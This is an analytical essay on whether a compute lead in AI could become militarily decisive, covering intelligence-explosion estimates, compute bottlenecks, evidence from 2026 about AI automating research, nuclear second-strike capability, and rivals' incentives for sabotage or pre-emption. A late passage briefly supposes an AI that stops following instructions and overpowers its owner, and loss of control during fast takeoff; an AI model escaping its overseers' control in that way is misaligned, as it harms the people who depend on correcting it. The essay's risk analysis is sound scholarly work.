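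If the leader then reaches a limit and stops improving, the rival catches up at month 18. The lead would be most valuable for a few weeks or months around its peak. What the leader could do in that time depends on how quickly it can turn better software into other advantages.

### How strong the feedback might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought drew on several such comparisons by Epoch AI. The most relevant one, for image recognition, gave a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought put r at about 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements these comparisons leave out, such as better prompting and new capabilities.

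It then lowered this estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year. More chips let them run more experiments and find methods that work only at a new scale. If the stock of chips stopped growing, both sources of progress would shrink. The revised range leaves open whether r is above or below 1.

Chan and colleagues used later estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), whose central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. At those values, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. But two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill describe the evidence for accelerating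 returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and argue that targeted experiments would settle more than further estimates from weak data.

Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first year. A leader could gain a great deal in that year before progress faded.

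### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers run on chips and need more chips to test their ideas. In the simple equation, a large enough workforce can make up for a shortage of experiments. If that assumption is wrong, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, research labour can replace experimental compute, and the condition for an explosion is the same as before. If it is below 1, the supply of compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

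Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies shifted heavily towards compute, which gave an elasticity of 2.58 and suggested that the two inputs are good substitutes. But models also grew over that period, so an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which would make extra labour useless without more experiments.

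The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and for lack of better figures the economists assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The assumption also fits poorly with an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

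Those who expect labour to replace compute point out that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought adds that a large AI workforce could design experiments better, find bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The reply is that better software makes the frontier model more powerful too, so an experiment that was close to the frontier last year is now small by comparison and may no longer show what works at the new frontier.

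Some algorithmic improvements do depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, which found that algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. The paper also considers an extreme case in which an algorithmic improvement helps only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. Capability, measured as effective compute, then stops rising at a level proportional to the square of compute. A country with five times its rival's chips would end up with 25 times the capability, and better algorithms could not raise the rival past the limit set by its own compute.

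A compute bottleneck would therefore make chips matter more relative to a country's other resources. China could not escape the bottleneck even by stealing an American model and using it to do research, because the model would face the same shortage of chips for experiments as China's human researchers.

Yet the same compute bottleneck would prevent the intelligence explosion, which is the main reason to expect a modest lead to become overwhelming. In Whitfill and Wu's first model, having five times as many chips of every kind speeds up a fully automated laboratory by a factor of 5^λ, whether or not compute is a bottleneck. With a bottleneck, however, the ratio of the leader's software quality to its rival's levels off at the ratio of their compute raised to the power r. If r is 1.4, a leader with five times the compute would end up with software nine or ten times as good.

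Extra compute helps the leader less if experiments have to be frontier-sized. If the leader uses its extra chips to train models five times as large as its rival's, each experiment also has to be five times as large, so it can run no more of them than its rival. The extra training compute gives it better models, but its algorithms improve no faster. To get ahead in algorithms, it would have to use less of that compute for training.

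Tasks that AI cannot do would also limit the value of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines: efficiency, which yields more AI research from each chip, and capability, which reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, the tasks depend on one another, so adding copies of an AI model helps less and less while some tasks still need people. A country with more chips would then gain more from training a better AI model than from running more copies of the one it has.

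Extra chips can't always save time, either. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and an explosion in which software doubled every month would be hard to sustain if each new generation took that long to train. Laboratories could keep improving the same model after its main training run, or use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain, which could cut the next run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. Any fixed delays that remain hold back the leader and the rival equally, so they reduce the advantage that chips can give.

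### Copying the leader and adding chips

The 15-month gap between the leader's explosion and the rival's depends on complete secrecy. Suppose the rival steals all the leader's software in month 10, when the leader has two months to go. The rival has fewer chips, so it needs four and a half months to make the same progress and reaches the explosion two and a half months after the leader. A single late theft would eliminate most of the lead gained from a five-to-one compute advantage.

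The effect of copying with a fixed delay depends on whether r is above or below 1. If r is below 1 and compute is fixed, the leader's progress slows, so its software from six months ago is soon almost as good as its current software. Its advantage in algorithms disappears, and only its extra chips remain. If r is above 1, the leader's progress speeds up, so a six-month delay leaves the rival further and further behind. To stop the gap from growing, the rival would have to keep shortening the delay.

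A rival might find it difficult to copy the leader's systems in a fast takeoff. Distillation works only on models that the rival can query, and laboratories use new systems internally before selling them. In a fast takeoff, they could go through several generations before releasing one. But a rival could use the leader's released models as research assistants as well as copying their answers, and its own AI researchers would probably get better at working out how the leader's systems were built. Theft would also be worth far more than it is now, which would justify much more spying.

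Real laboratories also keep adding chips. If both sides' compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, the recent rate for frontier training runs, a leader that would have taken 12 months to reach the explosion with a fixed number of chips takes nine. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute takes 16 months instead of 27. The gap shrinks from 15 months to seven because the rival soon has as many chips as the leader had at the start.

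When r is below 1, growing compute keeps progress from fading. The leader's software and compute settle into steady growth, and the rival follows the same path with a constant lag. With a five-to-one compute ratio and no spillover, that lag is about 13 months, the same as the lead under complete secrecy when algorithms improved at a steady rate. Automated research would increase the capability gained in each month of the lead but would not lengthen it.

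The leader may also add chips faster than its rival. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model and show that it could help to sustain acceleration even where software alone could not. It works more slowly than software improvement because data centres take time to build. Export controls break the loop for China, because a Chinese company with excellent models and plenty of customers could still be unable to buy the chips it needed.

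### Evidence from 2026

AI was doing a large and growing share of AI research by 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

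A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The two surveys may differ because Anthropic's staff had better models and more suitable work. They may also differ because people are poor judges of what they would have done without help. In 2025 METR had found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

Tests show larger gains, but on narrower tasks. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, which makes the task much easier to automate than deciding what to work on.

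Even a 52-fold improvement can have a small effect if it applies to only part of the work. If such code used half of a laboratory's compute, making it 52 times faster would not quite double the laboratory's overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of research than others, which would cause "growth spurts" that end when the parts it can't improve become the bottleneck. A leader that had such a spurt first would gain an advantage that lasted until its rival had the same spurt.

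AI shows signs of improving at the rest of the job. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

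Anthropic also asked Claude what to do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the scores are better evidence that Claude has improved than that it has better judgement than people.

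Later figures support the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. They also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare such gains with what an explosion would need. They asked how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity. They took the return to research as about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. They also estimated that doubling effective compute adds about four and a half points. On these estimates, each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more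 chips or people.

They estimate that the actual gain in research productivity was about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, the average gain was 9% per point. This estimate is generous because it takes the staff's answers at face value and assumes that AI gave no help at the start. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, research productivity would have to rise seven- or eightfold annually to meet the threshold, but at 9% per point it would rise a little over threefold.

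By this measure, the feedback loop as a whole was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, so a compute lead would bring a large but limited advantage. But the average may hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests each new model is more useful to researchers than the last. This growth also means research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, so if algorithmic progress doesn't speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

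Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when developers also began to use much more compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for running each model. Those changes could explain the acceleration even if AI did not speed up research. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

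In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist without causing an explosion if r were below 1, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods work. They recommend that laboratories track how much AI is speeding up their own research, which they consider the most relevant early sign of a rapid rise in capability.

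## When a lead in capability would be militarily decisive

Automated research would give the leader better software. To dominate its rivals, it would also have to turn that software into weapons or some other means of force, and get around their nuclear arsenals. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a country with superintelligence could do this with a lead of a few years, or perhaps a few months. Several specialists in nuclear strategy think this is very unlikely, though some are less sure if takeoff is very fast.

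### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a country with superintelligence to have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, and to put them to work on weapons. He predicts that they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles in a couple more, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple after that.

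Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a gap in technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times the defender's numbers against such positions. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors, stealth and tank sights. He concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

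His figures imply that if a century of progress takes ten years, an AI lead of two or three years would become a 20- to 30-year lead in weapons technology, the gap between the two armies in 1991. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the present ratio of American to Chinese compute would give a lead of nine and a half months, which would become about eight years in weapons technology at the same rate of progress. For that lead to match even the low end of the Gulf War gap, military research would have to run about 25 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century.

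Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold against a nuclear-armed state too. Better sensors would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of drones the size of mice could slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a country with a lead of a couple of years could destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses of its own.

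If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI could go from roughly human-level to far beyond it in that time. The first superintelligent systems might give their owner a decisive advantage even before they were widely deployed. They might shut down the other side's armed forces by hacking, guide small drone swarms to threaten its leaders, or design new biological weapons.

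*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and describes it as the beliefs that a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI automates AI research, and that the leader can then build weapons that cheaply neutralise any opponent.

### From designs to forces

The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained with them, and Iraq had no nuclear arsenal. For an AI lead to be as decisive against China or the United States, more conditions have to be met. The gap must be large when the leader acts. The leader needs time to build what its AI has designed, and enough secrecy or speed that the rival can't respond. It also has to avoid nuclear retaliation, and its government has to be willing to act.

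The political scientist James Fearon thinks people underrate how long it takes to turn a design into a working force. In a chapter of a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that even if an AI had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, with disagreements at every stage. He suspects that AI's biggest military effect may come from making a country's arms industry more efficient, which depends more on how well its government and society work than on its AI.

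Slow production also makes a software lead less valuable. Suppose both sides need two years to turn a design into weapons, and the rival has equivalent designs three months after the leader. The rival's weapons then arrive three months after the leader's, however far ahead the leader's AI was when it finished the designs. A three-month delay matters a great deal if robot factories double their output every month, but much less if doubling takes years.

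The need for time conflicts with the need for secrecy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it further in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy pointed out that a rival can see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and can prepare for it, but may not notice that the country has become much better at analysing intelligence it already collects.

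A leader only a few months ahead would therefore have to rely mostly on software, such as hacking and better analysis. With a lead of several years, it could build new hardware, but its rivals would also have that time to react. The sensor networks, drones and interceptors that Aschenbrenner describes fit the longer leads he discusses much better than his claim about a lead of months.

### What a disarming strike would require

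Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating force. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Faster economic growth alone would not remove that protection.

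To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight, with almost no failures. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher. The attacker then has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. A missile defence that stops nine in ten of the surviving warheads raises its chance of escaping unharmed to 90%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a decoy that fooled the attacker once would probably fool it many times. A country that disarmed China would also still face Russia's nuclear weapons.

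*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that AI could make such a strike possible. Pimpale argues that the obstacles have always been cost, not physics. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, so a country with a large AI lead could afford several enormous projects at once.

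### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and navies build the submarines to be quiet. Winter-Levy says they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that can detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that can pick up wakes.

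Pimpale would use radar satellites to spot moving submarines and laser satellites to find stationary ones up to 200 metres down, though the lasers need clear weather. Because satellites would catch only glimpses, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. Today's drones mostly lack the endurance for this, and Winter-Levy thinks the number required to cover even part of the ocean would be enormous. Chinese and Russian submarines tend to stay near home, where their own forces can protect them and interfere with an enemy's sensors. A navy can also jam the searchers or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

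Experts worried about this before anyone was planning for superintelligence. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argued that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of huge amounts of data, were already making submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also thought that new technologies together could let a state track both persistently.

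The Cold War offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. It was never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years. That forecast is less reassuring if 20 years of military research will take only two, as Aschenbrenner expects.

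Missing a single submarine could expose an attacker to as many as 200 warheads. Britain keeps its whole deterrent at sea, so a breakthrough in detecting submarines could disarm it. Russia and China would still have their missiles on land.

### Mobile launchers

Some of those missiles travel on large trucks, which hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures of the launchers are easy to get because China parades them through Beijing. AI could narrow down the area where each truck might be, so an attacker would need fewer nuclear warheads to bombard it.

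This is also the kind of improvement a rival might not notice, which makes mobile launchers more exposed than submarines in a fast takeoff. A report from RAND's 2017 workshops on the question warned that even a modest gain in tracking missiles might substantially undermine a country's sense of security, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

However, the defences are cheap. A country can hang netting over its roads, build decoy missile trucks or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites used to find them. Even a country far behind in AI can do all of this if it realises the danger in time. Some of these measures carry risks, since trucks carrying nuclear missiles have more accidents when they drive faster.

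AI could also improve the decoys. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. He also argues that combining so much uncertain data from different sensors may be a problem that no computer can solve. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. But even if a computer could solve it, the case against a disarming strike would hold, because the attacker still couldn't check beforehand that its AI had seen through every decoy.

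### Missile defence

A missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy puts the possible cost of an American system at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories, recognise decoys and design lighter interceptors. Rivals could respond by disguising their missile tests so that the AI learns from misleading data.

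Pimpale thinks AI could make it cheaper to stop nuclear missiles than to add them. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, stopping them would be cheaper. But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two weapons equally expensive.

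Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up about half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale reasonably answers that components are often expensive because of design and testing. The device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. An attacker that had already destroyed most of its rival's missiles would also need to stop only the rest.

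A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes.

One can always imagine an AI that would find those devices too, and Aschenbrenner mentions that an AI might deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon objects that we can't discuss policy sensibly if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he argues, destroying all work on AI would make more sense than racing for it, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

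### Command systems

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI does little to change that.

Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to matter here, though Winter-Levy admits it is also the hardest to assess. Attackers might already be able to exploit unknown flaws in these networks, and better AI would find more of them. But an attacker would probably have to stay inside a network for a long time to be ready to strike. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack had begun. The attacker could also rehearse only on a model built from what it knew about the network, which is one of the rival's best-kept secrets.

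Even a successful attack on a nuclear power's leaders and communications might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Fearon adds that damage to communications is temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A delay could still help an attacker that was ready to do either. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks an attacker could confuse them for long enough to matter, because missiles from a nearby submarine can cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

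### Whether a government would act

Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To act on this, the president would have to believe it and risk American cities on an untested operation. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union and chose not to attack. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate an attack and partly to their reluctance to start another war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, concludes that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but without enough certainty of success to justify the risk.

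How certain a government needs to be that a first strike would succeed depends on how much damage it would accept. Most academic theorists of deterrence think that destroying 90% of an arsenal is of little use, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) similarly argues that once a country can retaliate, additional capability adds nothing to its security. American policy has long reflected a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI that only improved the odds of a successful first strike would still give the leading country some power to coerce, because its threats to escalate would be more believable.

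Moral objections to a disarming strike might also weaken. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands. Even so, a country has little reason to risk a strike if it expects its lead to keep growing, and more reason if it expects to lose that lead soon.

The forum post also raises the possibility that a leader could avoid retaliation without disarming its rival. The leader could take away the rival's power in steps too small to justify a nuclear response, or use AI to manipulate the rival's decisions. Economic pressure, propaganda and cyberattacks have a poor record against nuclear-armed states on matters they care about, but nobody has tried them with superintelligence. Military superiority also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

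### A rival that is only slightly behind

Aschenbrenner mostly compares a country that has superintelligence with one that doesn't. A rival a few months behind might have a weaker superintelligence, which it could use to hide launchers and repair its networks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes hypothetical numbered levels of AI capability. People who want to race seem to assume that, at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

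There are several reasons to doubt that anyone will gain a militarily decisive lead. The history of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that they do not quickly bring military dominance, and military strength may still depend on having large numbers of weapons. Rivals can also steal models. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would reliably keep out the most capable states. A rival that feared defeat might also turn to sabotage.

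Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call these considerations inconclusive and lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly. In their table of payoffs, the value of racing alone falls from four to three, the same as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the better choice when the other side holds back. But they chose the numbers to illustrate an ordering. If they had lowered the payoff to three and a half, racing would still have been better, so the table can't show how unlikely a decisive advantage has to be before racing stops making sense.

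The best reply to them is that a small delay can become a large gap when progress accelerates. If AI gains one level a year, a rival six months behind is at most one level behind. If it gains a level every two weeks, the same rival is 13 levels behind, nearly the gap in their example.

This reply succeeds only if the acceleration lasts long enough, the rival doesn't shorten its delay by copying or theft, and the leader acts before its own progress slows and the rival catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument holds if any one of these conditions fails, or if a decisive gap is larger than any that acceleration can produce.

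They argue that an intelligence explosion would make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. That is a good reason to value winning less, but it does not show that the gap between two countries would stay small if the leader kept control.

### Large advantages that are not decisive

An advantage can be very useful without giving its holder power over every rival. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate in March 2025 that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a "splendid first cyber strike" that would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind (The Washington Times, 2025). But a country that could no longer retaliate with cyberattacks might still have its nuclear missiles.

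Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a real, smaller example. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

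That would have been a serious advantage, but Anthropic does not suggest that it would have let China dominate the United States. It would also have been temporary. By July, the best Chinese model then available was only four months behind in cyber skills, according to CAISI's tests, and later models can't exploit bugs that Firefox's makers have already fixed. Cyber capabilities can be used without a long wait for factories to be built, so even a lead of a few months can be useful. For such a lead to be decisive, the leader would have to use it to do something that the rival could not undo after catching up, such as disabling and then destroying the rival's nuclear forces.

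A temporary advantage could still decide a limited war. Fearon thinks whoever first uses AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. He also worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour defenders in general, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. A country that could secure its own networks and disable its enemy's would be an exception, at least for a while.

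Governments can prepare for such advantages without winning the race to AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whichever country reaches AGI first.

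## How a rival might respond: sabotage, pre-emption and the deterrence proposal

The more power a lead in AI would bring, the more reason a rival has to stop the leader before it gains that power. A country that expects to lose export markets will probably tolerate the loss, but one that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may decide that sabotage, or even war, is less dangerous than waiting. Anyone who values a compute lead because it could end in dominance therefore has to consider whether a rival would let the leader keep it.

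Governments have considered such attacks before. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). They did not go through with it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate at the time, but both countries have them now.

### Why racing could provoke an attack

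Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, used this problem to argue against a new Manhattan Project for AGI, which a US congressional commission had just recommended. For the sake of argument, they granted the two assumptions that make racing attractive: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. There is little to win if the first assumption is false, and the rival is probably not racing if the second is.

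On these assumptions, a nuclear-armed country that saw a rival close to success would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think the leader can avoid this risk only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would do, if it can hide its progress, or if its rivals expect to win. But if rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would do, the leader would have no reason to race them. Secrecy looks unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. And rivals will expect to win only if the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

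A rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, and an 11-to-one disadvantage in compute would remove much of that hope. Amodei wants a wide lead because an even race leaves neither country room to slow down, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, such a lead also makes an attack more likely. Spying could reduce the pressure to attack, since a rival that can steal the leader's models has less need to destroy them, but the theft would also remove most of the lead.

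Even without a war, they see two more dangers. An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it stopped following instructions. A lead becomes decisive most easily when capabilities rise very fast, which leaves little time to learn how to control each new system. If the owner did keep control, a company, a project leader or part of the security services would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier.

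None of this counts against the more modest case for a lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument shows that racing is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than holding back. In one of their examples, the US government estimates a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the US builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead.

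Katzke and Futerman answer that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets ten if both hold back and one if both race. A country that races alone gets two, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth nine instead of two, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Their payoffs assume that winning the race is worth very little, which supporters of racing dispute.

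### Whether a rival would really attack

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a similar case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), with a slightly different list of dangers. They keep war and loss of control but replace concentrated power at home, which they mention only briefly, with the risk of losing the race. An American lead today does not guarantee that the United States would finish first.

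Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI project, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

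Misjudging a rival's strength could also start a war. Countries can count planes and missiles, but they have no good way to measure AI capability, so each side could enter a crisis believing it would win.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little sign of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who blames the idea that China is racing almost entirely on American organisations. They add that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman's assumption that governments see the stakes does not yet hold for China, which makes both a Chinese race and a Chinese attack less likely. That could change quickly after a sudden jump in American capability, because the same seven-to-one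 compute ratio might then look far more threatening to Beijing.

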